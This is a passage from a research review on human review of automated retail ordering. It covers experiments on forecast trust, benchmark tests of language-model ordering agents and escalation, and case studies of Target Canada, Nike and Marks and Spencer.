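In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier found a more hopeful result with business forecasts. People seemed to rely less on advice that was worse than their own judgement when they saw an interval instead of a single figure. Gaertig and Simmons may have got a different result because they showed a best guess beside the interval, which people could copy. An interval alone makes people choose a number themselves. But the benefit weakened as the intervals became less informative. Very wide intervals usually contain little information, so the display may help least with the forecasts that a width rule sends to planners.

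These experiments compared ways of presenting a forecast. None used the interval to decide which cases people saw, so they don't test a review rule.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Researchers often describe people as trusting software too little or too much. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* shows how one habit can produce both errors. In an online experiment, people forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions to help them. They sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to combine the two predictions in the same proportion every time:

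final forecast = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

The weight w stayed much the same whether or not the person knew something useful. This raised prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

If we ignore random variation in the bottled water example, the system's forecast of 100 bottles every week is right in nineteen weeks out of twenty. In the twentieth, a fun run raises demand to 180, and the planner knows about it. In ordinary weeks, the planner has a vague feeling that demand will be 80. If w is 0.5, the planner's forecast is halfway between the system's forecast and the planner's own estimate, which is 90 in ordinary weeks and 140 in the week of the fun run.

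| | Error in each ordinary week | Error in fun-run week | Total over 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept the system's forecast | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Always average the two forecasts | 10 | 40 | 230 |
| Change only the fun-run forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner who averages the two forecasts does nearly three times as badly as one who never changes anything, despite having valuable information. No constant weight removes the error, because the right weight is 0 in ordinary weeks and 1 in the week of the fun run.

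Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's advice, and researchers have linked it to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. The results depend partly on what researchers ask people to do with the advice. Harvey and De Baets (2025) note that people predicting an outcome from several clues preferred algorithms until they saw the outcomes, then switched to human forecasts. Experiments that used a series of past values had found the opposite, but they let people adjust their own forecasts after seeing advice, whereas the experiments with clues asked people to choose between forecasts. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose between forecasts of a series, the results no longer conflicted. Planners who can only accept or reject an order may therefore react differently to the system's mistakes from those who can edit the quantity.

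In the study by McKinley and colleagues, people also reacted more strongly to a system's errors when it was labelled AI. They usually changed forecasts in the right direction, lowering those that had been too high and raising those that had been too low. But two systems with the same record of errors need the same correction, so at least one group must have corrected by the wrong amount.

Overreacting to forecast errors makes forecasts less accurate when the errors are pure chance. Suppose the pasta forecast is right on average. A planner who shifts each forecast by a quarter of the last error raises the mean squared error by about 6%, and one who shifts it by half raises it by 25%. If the AI label led planners to shift by half instead of a quarter, their forecasts would get worse even though the software hadn't changed.

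A good record can lead people to rely on advice too much. In another experiment by Daschner and Obermaier, some people learned how the advice had performed compared with their own forecasts. They then used the advice more, even when it was worse than what they would have forecast alone. A planner who has seen the system forecast better than they did for nine weeks may accept a forecast in the tenth that is wrong because somebody forgot to enter a promotion.

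Part of the reason may be that checking takes effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that the usual incentives encourage people to rely too much on AI advice. In its experiment with 180 people, a different incentive scheme significantly reduced this over-reliance. A retailer that pays planners to clear their queue quickly gives them a similar reason to accept every recommendation.

Researchers have much less evidence on how many bad orders people let through. In few forecasting or ordering experiments do they plant an error, such as an out-of-date case size or a lorry that never arrived, and count how many people catch it. The 20% to 61% rise in error combines misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, so it can't show how often people accept bad orders. A firm could run such a test itself by adding a few false orders to the queue and cancelling them before they reach the supplier.

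### Explanations, performance figures and supervisors

The researchers who identified the constant-weight habit tested two remedies in separate experiments. In one, they told people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. A planner who knows that the system has the weather forecast but no list of local events is less likely to count a hot weekend twice and can adjust for a fun run. In the other experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

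Feddersen (2024) studied how people adjust demand forecasts when they can see more of the algorithm's workings, and found that the extra detail could overwhelm those without enough training. People were most satisfied with the system that explained nothing. Satisfaction is a poor measure of forecast accuracy, but a list of inputs is probably easier to use than a full account of the model.

*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments in which managers placing real orders saw information about an ordering algorithm's past performance. Both favourable and unfavourable information improved their orders, and unfavourable information helped more. Simple algorithm aversion would predict the reverse, because news of the algorithm's failures should drive managers away from good advice. The researchers found that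 the information worked partly by making managers follow the algorithm and partly by making them think harder.

The figures helped most with products that had low sales and high uncertainty, and they helped weaker managers more than stronger ones. This somewhat supports giving planners extra help with uncertain orders, but it doesn't show that planners should review those orders, because some of the improvement came from managers following the algorithm more closely.

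Some firms have a second person check the planner's changes. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments on this arrangement. An AI system made a forecast, a planner could revise it, and participants acted as the supervisor who chose between the two versions. Participants who saw only the overall probability that a planner's revision would improve the forecast were too optimistic and anchored on the mean.

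In the second experiment, the guidance gave separate probabilities according to the direction and size of the revision. Widening the differences between these probabilities didn't by itself significantly change how much supervisors used the guidance, but giving more detail increased its use when the differences were large.

Suppose a planner makes equal numbers of cuts and increases to a forecast, 70% of the cuts and 40% of the increases improve it, and improvements and mistakes are the same size. A supervisor who accepts every revision picks the better forecast 55% of the time. One who accepts every cut and rejects every increase does so 65% of the time. A supervisor who accepts 55% of each, because 55% of revisions help overall, does so only about half the time. If the firm knows these rates, it could apply the second rule automatically and ask the supervisor about only the revisions the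 planner has given a reason for.

### What student subjects and artificial demand leave out

Professional buyers' orders are also pulled towards average demand, so the use of students isn't the main weakness of these experiments when they study that bias. It may matter more for algorithm aversion. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites research in which practitioners were more reluctant than students to follow algorithms, so student experiments may understate how often planners override good advice.

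*Individual differences in the newsvendor problem* tested experienced supply chain professionals and people from a university business school. Those who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuitive answer, chased demand less when the best order was at or above average demand. The score predicted performance better than what people had studied at college did.

The artificial demand is a bigger problem. Schweitzer and Cachon's students knew the exact distribution and had no news about the next round, so any departure from the best order was a mistake. In the earlier test for review, h·G − d·L, h is the chance of improving on the best order, which was zero in this experiment. The experiment can therefore measure only the harm people do. The game screen in Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment likewise shows everything needed for each order. The experiment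 with 20 products and private information is closer to a real review, because participants could have information that the algorithm lacked.

Demand in the wodget and newspaper games also followed the same distribution throughout, so reacting to the last round's demand was a waste of effort. In a shop, two weeks of unusually low sales might mean that a rival has opened nearby, and a planner may be right to react, though the same reaction counts as an error in an experiment with stable demand.

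Real planners also face higher stakes and a much heavier workload than the students in these experiments. Schweitzer and Cachon paid one randomly chosen student according to the profit earned in the game, while a store manager may have to explain an empty shelf or a bin of spoiled food. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* cites evidence that people who handle many products are more prone to ordering biases. The students had only the wodget to think about, whereas a planner with hundreds of orders to check before the supplier's deadline has little time to work out how much of an unusual quantity is safety stock.

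## Tests of language models as ordering agents with human review

A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can do some of a planner's checking in advance because it can process text as well as numbers. It can use a product description, the date and a delivery record to accept or change the formula's order, and generate an explanation of a sentence or two. The planner then reviews the model's order instead of the formula's.

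A model that detects the overdue pasta delivery would recommend 78 packs instead of 38 and report that the lorry never arrived, which the planner could check with one phone call.

Baek and colleagues built such an arrangement and tested it with and without people. For each order, their model received the stock figures, past demand, the formula's recommendation and notes it had written in earlier periods. For real products it also received the date and a description. The model's instructions listed the formula's weaknesses, including that it can't detect lost shipments.

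### Scores on 1,320 simulated cases

InventoryBench, the benchmark that Baek and colleagues created for the test, has 720 cases with artificial demand and 600 based on weekly sales of 200 clothing products. Each case starts with five past demand figures and runs for about 50 orders. Delivery is immediate, takes four periods, or is unreliable, with orders taking one to three periods or never arriving.

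The score is the profit on sales minus the cost of holding stock, divided by the profit from serving every customer with no stock left over. Negative scores count as zero. A perfect score is often impossible, because a shop that starts with no stock and waits four periods for its first delivery must lose sales. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SabreAgent* that even an agent with perfect knowledge of demand and deliveries would score 0.866.

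Baek and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. The table shows the results for Gemini, which did best. The figures for each type of delivery combine scores that Liu and colleagues recomputed from the published results.

| | All cases | Immediate delivery | Four-period wait | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 |
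| Model forecasts, formula sets the order | 0.501 | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 |
| Model revises the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 |

About four-fifths of the gain from letting the model revise orders came from the cases with unreliable delivery. For one strap top, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. Gemini inferred that several shipments were lost and only 390 units remained, and ordered 210. When delivery was reliable, letting the model forecast and the formula set the order worked better.

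The model also found patterns in noise. In one case, demand varied randomly around 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After demand reached 145 in one period, Gemini recorded a shift to a higher level and forecast 145 to 150 for the next. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63, and Gemini then recorded a downward trend. When demand was steady in this way and delivery was reliable, the formula scored 0.802 alone and 0.771 after the model's revisions.

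Costs had little influence on the model's orders. Gemini working alone had stock left over in 74% of periods when the costs called for ordering at the 0.50 quantile, and in 76% when they called for the 0.95 quantile. The formula's share of periods with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%. By contrast, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models' orders clustered near the best quantity in the simpler newsvendor task. A planner reviewing a model's orders for low-margin products should probably look for excess stock first.

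### People reviewing the model's orders

In the classroom experiment, 69 people played an ordering game with three clothing products. Each person managed each product under a different arrangement, assigned at random. In one, they reviewed the formula's orders. In another, they reviewed the model's orders and reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders, and they could give it written guidance every four periods. They completed 187 of 207 possible games.

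| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Model revises the formula's order, no person | 0.482 |
| Person reviews every order from the model | 0.534 |
| Model orders, person gives occasional guidance | 0.464 |

Reviewers of the model's orders also scored about 0.07 higher than reviewers of the formula's orders, after adjusting for differences between people and products.

People helped most visibly with the trousers, where a quarter of orders were expected never to arrive. The model sometimes followed the formula without allowing for these losses, and people raised its orders. They also cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn. The model makes the same kinds of correction to the formula, and Baek and colleagues think people and the model worked well together because they didn't always miss the same things.

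Reviewing every order probably beat occasional guidance because people could act at once and choose the exact quantity. If a shipment goes missing just after a pause for guidance, three more orders may go out before the person can comment. The guidance was also vague. One participant told the model to "be very aggressive", which left the quantity up to the model. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap.

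Participants in the experiment saw every order for one product at a time, so it doesn't test a review queue, where a planner responsible for thousands of products would see only the orders that a rule had selected and have less time for each. The game showed demand even when the product had sold out, so participants couldn't mistake low sales for low demand, as the supermarket staff may have done.

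### How many people the model helped

A higher average doesn't prove that anyone did better with the model than both that person and the model would have done alone. The average could also rise because weak players copied the model while strong players ignored it. Comparing each person's scores with and without the model would settle this, but nobody played the same product twice.

Baek and colleagues therefore compared people who reviewed only the formula's orders with people who reviewed the model's orders. For each person in the first group, they took the higher of that person's score and the model's own score. Suppose 70% of these figures are 0.5 or lower, but only 30% of the second group scored 0.5 or lower. Then at least 40% of people must have moved from 0.5 or lower to above 0.5. The researchers looked for the score at which this gap was largest.

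| | Minimum share who did better with the model | 95% confidence interval | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 60.5% | 36% to 81% | +0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | 12% to 58% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 16% to 66% | +0.022 |

"Alone" here means without the language model; these people still saw the formula's recommendation. Only the average gain for swimwear was clearly above zero. For the blazer, some people gained but the average fell slightly, so others must have done worse than the better of the two alternatives.

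The lower estimates are also less certain than they look. Each group had only about 21 people, so a largest gap of 0.15 or 0.2 could easily appear by chance even if the groups did not really differ. Because the method uses the largest gap, it tends to overstate the minimum in small samples. The swimwear result is much harder to explain by chance than the other two.

### Later results with a better formula

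Liu and colleagues at JD.com have since scored 0.631 on the benchmark without using a language model during ordering. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash beforehand to draw a seasonal sales curve for each product and to help choose an ordering rule for unreliable deliveries. Statistical software then placed all the orders. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which models write the ordering rule instead of placing each order.

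Most of the improvement came from the new formula. Without the language model's contributions, it still scored 0.618, compared with 0.538 when Gemini revised the old formula. The comparison somewhat favours the new formula, because Liu and colleagues designed it around the benchmark's cost rules and made some choices after seeing its test results. Their software could also detect lost orders one period later from the benchmark's stock totals. A shop whose records still list lost goods as in transit wouldn't have that information.

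They then let DeepSeek adjust each of the finished system's orders, within limits, in 124 cases. The adjustments lowered the score by 0.030 for real products with a four-period wait and raised it by 0.010 for real products with unreliable delivery. In the other four groups, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. When the recommendation is better, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct but can still spoil good orders. The same may apply to people, who improved on the weaker formula in the classroom experiment.

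All nine public language-model results in Liu and colleagues' comparison come from the three models that Baek and colleagues tested. Newer models have since replaced those three, so the scores may understate what a current model could add.

### Overreaction and unstable orders

Reading news is one of the main reasons to use a language model for ordering, but a model can react too strongly to it. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain with a factory, an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. A warning gave a 50% chance that a typhoon would close the importer's port for three days. Average demand was 4 units a day, so the expected shortfall was

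0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units

The language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a formula-run chain that added a buffer of this size. Most also stocked up at the wholesaler and retailer, which the port didn't supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs for all four models, significantly so for two, while the best formula saved a little. A planner could catch such orders by comparing the extra quantity with the expected shortfall multiplied by the probability of the event.

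A model may also place different orders in the same situation. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, the best set-up had costs up to 80% lower than student teams. But models without further training could place very different orders when the researchers repeated a game with identical demand. Asking the model several times and combining the answers didn't solve the problem. Spending limits helped by blocking panic orders, and further training on simulated supply chains helped more.

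*MANGO Arena* (2026) found that models tended to order in bursts. One retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, although ordering had no fixed cost that would justify batches. The models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but in five of six comparisons the whole supply chain scored lower than under simple rules. A rule that holds an order for human review when its size differs greatly from the previous order's would catch many of these orders, even when demand for the product was steady.

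Models did even worse when they had to run a whole business. In *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop for a year, the best of eight models ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. That task also includes managing cash and dealing with suppliers' problems, so the result is weak evidence about ordering alone.

### Stated confidence as a review rule

A firm could ask the model how likely each order is to be right and send the doubtful ones to a planner, much as Flowr's instructions use a confidence threshold of 0.70. The closest evidence comes from other tasks, where models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether they were right.

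DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested when eight models would hand a decision to a person. In the task labelled demand forecasting, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, not how much stock to order. Other tasks included loan approvals and content moderation. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed over decisions, and found this confidence was too high in 66% of the conditions.

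A model's confidence can be accurate on average but far off in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high. If it made similar errors when ordering stock, a confidence threshold could send sound orders for one product group to planners and release bad orders for another without review.

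Training can improve a model's confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on the outcomes of text-based games and online shopping tasks. The chance that a successful step had a higher confidence score than an unsuccessful one rose from near 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to between 0.68 and 0.85.

The trained model was better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In stock ordering, such confidence might identify products that the model usually gets wrong without showing which week's order is wrong, in which case a list of difficult products would be about as useful.

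### When a model asks for help

Even a model with accurate confidence needs a sensible threshold for asking for help. Under Chow's rule, if a wrong decision costs four times as much as a person's time, the model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and found the accuracy at which each would ask for help half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, from the same company. If a retailer switched between models like these, its review queue could grow or shrink sharply even if its orders stayed the same.

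Stating the costs and letting GPT-5-mini reason for longer raised its share of correct decisions about when to ask from 65% to 87%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made nearly all its decisions correctly, but it still needed to be given the likely accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. A firm would therefore need its own record of how often the model's orders turn out well for each kind of product.

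These tests also treat the person's answer as correct by definition, so they leave out harmful overrides.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty partway through long research tasks were of limited use for predicting whether an agent would fail. A stock-ordering agent might likewise give little warning before a run of poor orders, though the study didn't test ordering.

An agent can also ask a person for facts instead of approval. Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, had a language model ask a shop owner for details such as delivery times and storage limits, then passed the answers to software that calculated an ordering policy. Costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o made the ordering decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o all the correct facts didn't significantly improve its results, so its main weakness was the calculation.

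The shop owner was another language model, trained on hundreds of real conversations, so the result doesn't show how well busy managers would answer. The questions also came before ordering began. Duan and colleagues didn't test a weekly question about local events, which might bring in news such as the fun run.

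## Case reports and accounts from planning teams

In most experiments on overrides, the ordering system works and the people using it have no reason to want bad orders. In practice, either condition can fail. At Target Canada, analysts could improve their performance scores by switching off replenishment. Nike ordered the wrong shoes after installing new planning software, and a cyberattack left Marks and Spencer ordering food by hand. The accounts come from former employees, shareholders' lawyers and the companies themselves, so some parts are much better documented than others.

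### Target Canada and the in-stock score

Target, an American discount chain, opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 and filed for creditor protection there in January 2015. Castaldo's *The Last Days of Target* draws on interviews with close to 30 former employees, who spoke anonymously. Target declined to comment on specific issues.

Target's replenishment system had a function, controlled by young business analysts, that requested more of a product from the warehouses when a store ran out. The company judged the analysts on the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a vice-president would call to demand an explanation if the figure was low. In 2014, a small group of employees discovered that some analysts were switching the function off, which stopped the system from reporting the product as out of stock.

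Suppose an analyst has 100 products and 20 of them are out of stock, giving an in-stock score of 80%. The analyst switches off automatic ordering for 15 of the 20. If the system drops those products from the count, the score rises to 80 out of 85, or 94%. If it counts them as in stock, the score rises to 95%. The shelves are as empty as before, and they will probably stay empty for longer because nothing now triggers a delivery.

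An override like this has nothing to do with demand. It also makes the evidence on whether overrides help unreliable, because anyone comparing the in-stock score before and after would conclude that the analysts had improved availability.

The claim that the function was off for many products is well supported. When a new president ordered staff to activate it fully, the company saw for the first time how low its in-stock percentages were. It is less certain why the function was off. One former employee said the analysts had worked out how to game the system, but two people involved in the discovery said human error may have played a part, since the software was new and staff didn't fully understand it. Castaldo gives no figure for the products affected or the sales lost.

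The practice was probably not the main cause of the empty shelves. A team of investigators estimated that the product data in Target's main system were about 30% accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in the United States. The worst forecasts came from people. The forecasting software needed years of sales history, so buyers instead used optimistic projections from the American headquarters. Some asked suppliers, who predicted that Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain that had previously occupied the sites. The warehouses overflowed while the shops ran short.

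Target had also officially switched off automatic replenishment in its first three stores because the system had the wrong dimensions for products and shelves, so staff checked each shelf by hand. That was a reasonable response to bad data, but a log that recorded only "on" or "off" would not show whether replenishment was off for that reason or because an analyst was protecting a score. The company later built a tool that showed when replenishment was off and whether there was a legitimate reason, such as a seasonal product. It also took the controls away from analysts for some products.

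Another late repair was a check on the data. If somebody entered a barcode number with a missing digit, the system held the purchase order until they corrected it. Like many of the tests in SAP's spare-parts software, this review rule checks for a known fault.

### Nike's duplicated and missing orders

In June 2000, Nike began using planning software from i2 Technologies to work out what to order from its shoe factories. The following February, it cut its forecast of quarterly earnings from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents and partly blamed the new systems. Duvall (2001), in *Nikes Supply Woes Could Signal Broader Trend*, reported that Nike estimated its lost revenue at $80 million to $100 million.

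The strongest evidence about the orders is what Nike told investors, quoted in *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002), a court opinion on a shareholder claim. Nike's chief financial officer said the company had ordered too many of some shoes before it had firm orders from retailers, and had failed to order others from the factory on time, although customers had already ordered them. Bad forecasts could explain the excess but not the late orders, because Nike already knew that customers wanted those shoes.

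The shareholders also alleged that the system had sent double orders for millions of unpopular shoes and lost ordering data after six to eight weeks. The judge dismissed their complaint because it lacked enough detail to suggest that executives had deliberately misled investors, but allowed them to file a new one. The judge didn't decide whether the claims about the software were true. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a 2004 magazine article, makes similar claims but draws on court documents, so it isn't fully independent support. The popular shoe that ran short was the Air Jordan in CIO's account but the Air Force One in the complaint. Neither account compares the forecasts with actual demand, so they don't show how wrong the forecasts were.

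Nike had about 200 planners using the system. If a planner wants 50,000 pairs and the software sends the order twice, the total of 100,000 should be easy to spot as a mistake, provided the planner has a record of the earlier order. If the software really did delete orders after six to eight weeks, planners could no longer look up what they had asked each factory to make.

The shareholders said that Nike also had daily and weekly reports from a separate order confirmation system, which might have revealed the problem. The judge noted that they hadn't said what the reports contained or which executives had read them. The idea that anyone at Nike had a fair chance to catch the orders in time is therefore an inference. Nike admitted to CIO that its planners had too little training before the system went live.

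The two companies disagreed about the cause. According to Duvall, i2 said the trouble came more from connecting to suppliers' and customers' systems than from the software itself. Nike told CIO that the software was slow, had bugs and didn't integrate well. An analyst quoted by Baseline, a technology magazine, cited both i2's inexperience with shoe and clothing companies and Nike's demands. Nike had also chosen to install the software while still running its old computer systems, which required heavy customisation. The new software and the way Nike installed it probably caused much of the damage together, but there isn't enough evidence to divide the blame more exactly.

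Nike later moved its short- and medium-range shoe planning to SAP software, which relied more on actual orders, but people still checked the results. A Nike vice-president told CIO that the company trusted the computer models more for reliable sellers and gave planners' intuition a bigger role for new or volatile products. This is close to a rule that sends uncertain forecasts to people. Nike's planners could also talk to retailers, which gave them information the models lacked. The company published no comparison of forecasts with and without the planners' changes, so this case doesn't show whether the approach worked.

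### Marks and Spencer without its systems

Marks and Spencer (M&S), a British food and clothing retailer, discovered on 19 April 2025 that attackers had got into its computer systems, and shut down many of those systems to limit the damage. M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports that the company introduced manual processes to keep forecasting, ordering and replenishment going. Staff had no recommendations to review, so this was a loss of the system rather than a failure of review.

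M&S's operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. The company attributes this largely to price reductions and waste caused by allocating stock by hand. On food sales of roughly £4.5 billion, the drop of 3.1 percentage points equals about £140 million, though other costs, such as a new packaging levy, caused some of it. S&P Global (2025), a credit-rating company, wrote in May that reduced availability had hurt food sales and that manual processes had added waste and logistics costs.

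Empty shelves and extra waste can occur together if stock goes to the wrong shops. Waste can also rise even if nobody makes a poor decision. Suppose demand for a chilled meal averages 100 and the system's forecast has a standard deviation of 20. Without the system, staff forecast less precisely, and the standard deviation rises to 40. To keep the chance of running out at 25%, they have to raise the stock from 113 meals to 127, which doubles the expected number of unsold meals from about 16 to 33. These figures are invented, but M&S does say it was protecting availability for customers.

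Waste fell once the systems were back. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports that the food business made £444.5 million over the year, only £89.1 million of it in the first half, down from £491.8 million the year before. The second half includes Christmas, so comparing the halves exaggerates the effect of restoring the systems. By the following autumn, Asharq Al-Awsat's *M&S Profit Rebounds from Cyberattack but Clothing Drags on Recovery* (2026) reported strong trading in food.

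M&S's losses don't measure what automated ordering is worth in normal times, because its warehouse systems were down too and staff had to improvise at short notice. A shop that always ordered by hand would already have records and routines for doing so.

### Keeping the skill to order by hand

M&S's chairman told MPs that shop staff had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The company's general counsel advised other firms to make sure they could operate with pen and paper.

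The Co-op, another British food retailer that criminals attacked that month, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that it had relied on continuity plans for two weeks to do tasks such as ordering food for its stores. It had paper-based back-ups, but its secretary said the key question was how often a company tests them. Neither retailer measured whether its staff had lost the skill of ordering, and some staff may never have learned it.

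Researchers have raised the same concern about other skilled work. Amaya and Holweg's *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work* discusses earlier research suggesting that replacing expertise with algorithms may hinder learning in the long run. Their own study used interviews with staff and managers at a multinational energy firm and doesn't cover stock ordering.

Reviewing orders may preserve only part of a planner's skill in calculating them. A planner who accepts or changes a recommended order of 38 packs of pasta gets little practice at working out the quantity from sales and stock figures. For practice, a firm could ask planners to calculate a few orders before they see the system's recommendations. It could then compare both sets of orders with later demand.

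### How much time planners have

At the British retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied, four people handled 26,000 forecasts a week. Even if each worked 40 hours and did nothing else, they had at most 22 seconds per forecast. If they had known in advance which 8% to 14% they would change, they could have spent about three to five minutes on each of those. Choosing the right orders for review can therefore give reviewers time to phone the shop instead of only glancing at the forecast.

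Target Canada's attempt to correct its product data shows how quickly checking can become impossible. In autumn 2012, the company stopped its merchandising staff's normal work for a "data week". A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 pieces of information each, a total of 75,000 to 120,000 entries. A buyer working 60 hours would have had two or three seconds for each entry, and staff were also supposed to confirm the details with suppliers. The exercise took two weeks instead of one. It removed the worst errors, but departments were still running more checks the next year.

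These averages are hours divided by items, so they don't show how planners spend their time. A planner may accept 50 orders at a glance and then spend half an hour on one.

### Blame and the reasons for overrides

Blame can distort an order even when a planner isn't hiding anything. Suppose each pasta stockout brings an angry call from head office, and the planner starts to act as if a missing pack cost nine times as much as a leftover one, instead of three times. The best stock level for the planner then rises from about 113 packs to 126, which is 13 more than is best for the shop. A planner whose manager complains mainly about waste has an incentive to order too little, much like the car-parts managers who gave in to store owners worried about tying up cash.

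People may also notice a problem and keep quiet about it. A month before Target Canada's first stores opened, senior staff knew about its supply problems. Two of them voiced strong concerns at a meeting, but nobody openly proposed a delay. A former employee told Castaldo that nobody had wanted to be the one to call it a disaster. That decision was about store openings, but a planner who thinks a large order is wrong may face a similar choice if holding it would delay a launch.

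A firm has to record reasons to separate the good ones from the bad. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, notes that forecasters typically make their adjustments outside the forecasting system, which makes their judgement hard to track and evaluate. At the British retailer studied in this doctoral thesis, planners also changed the forecasting model itself, for example by adding a variable for a special event. They could identify important events, but they added variables inconsistently and too often. A log of changed quantities would not include these model changes, even though just one can affect many products.

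Suppose a firm finds that 60 of 100 overrides improved the order. Planners gave "local event" as the reason for half of the 100, and 45 of those helped. They gave "looks too high" for the other 50, and only 15 of those helped. The firm should keep the first kind and question the second. The overall figure of 60% would not show this difference. But if planners learn that "local event" is never questioned, they may start to give it for every override. The firm would then have to check some reasons against outside evidence, such as a council's list of events.

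### Why public failures don't give a failure rate

The public knows about Nike's orders because the company had to explain a fall in earnings. Target Canada's problems attracted attention because the business collapsed, and M&S had to tell customers and investors why its online shop had closed. When a planner spots a double order and cancels it, the company has no such reason to announce it. Public cases therefore include few of the errors that review catches, and may make planners look worse at catching errors than they are.

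These cases also do not show how common serious failures are. Suppose 1,000 firms use automated ordering. If 1% of them (ten firms) have a serious failure and one in ten failures becomes public, the public learns of one case. The public also learns of one case if 20% (200 firms) have a serious failure and one in 200 failures becomes public.

The companies were also in unusual situations. Target Canada and Nike were introducing new systems, and M&S was recovering from a crime. A retailer whose system has run steadily for five years may have a very different failure rate. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to choose a group of such firms in advance and follow all of them, including those where nothing went wrong.
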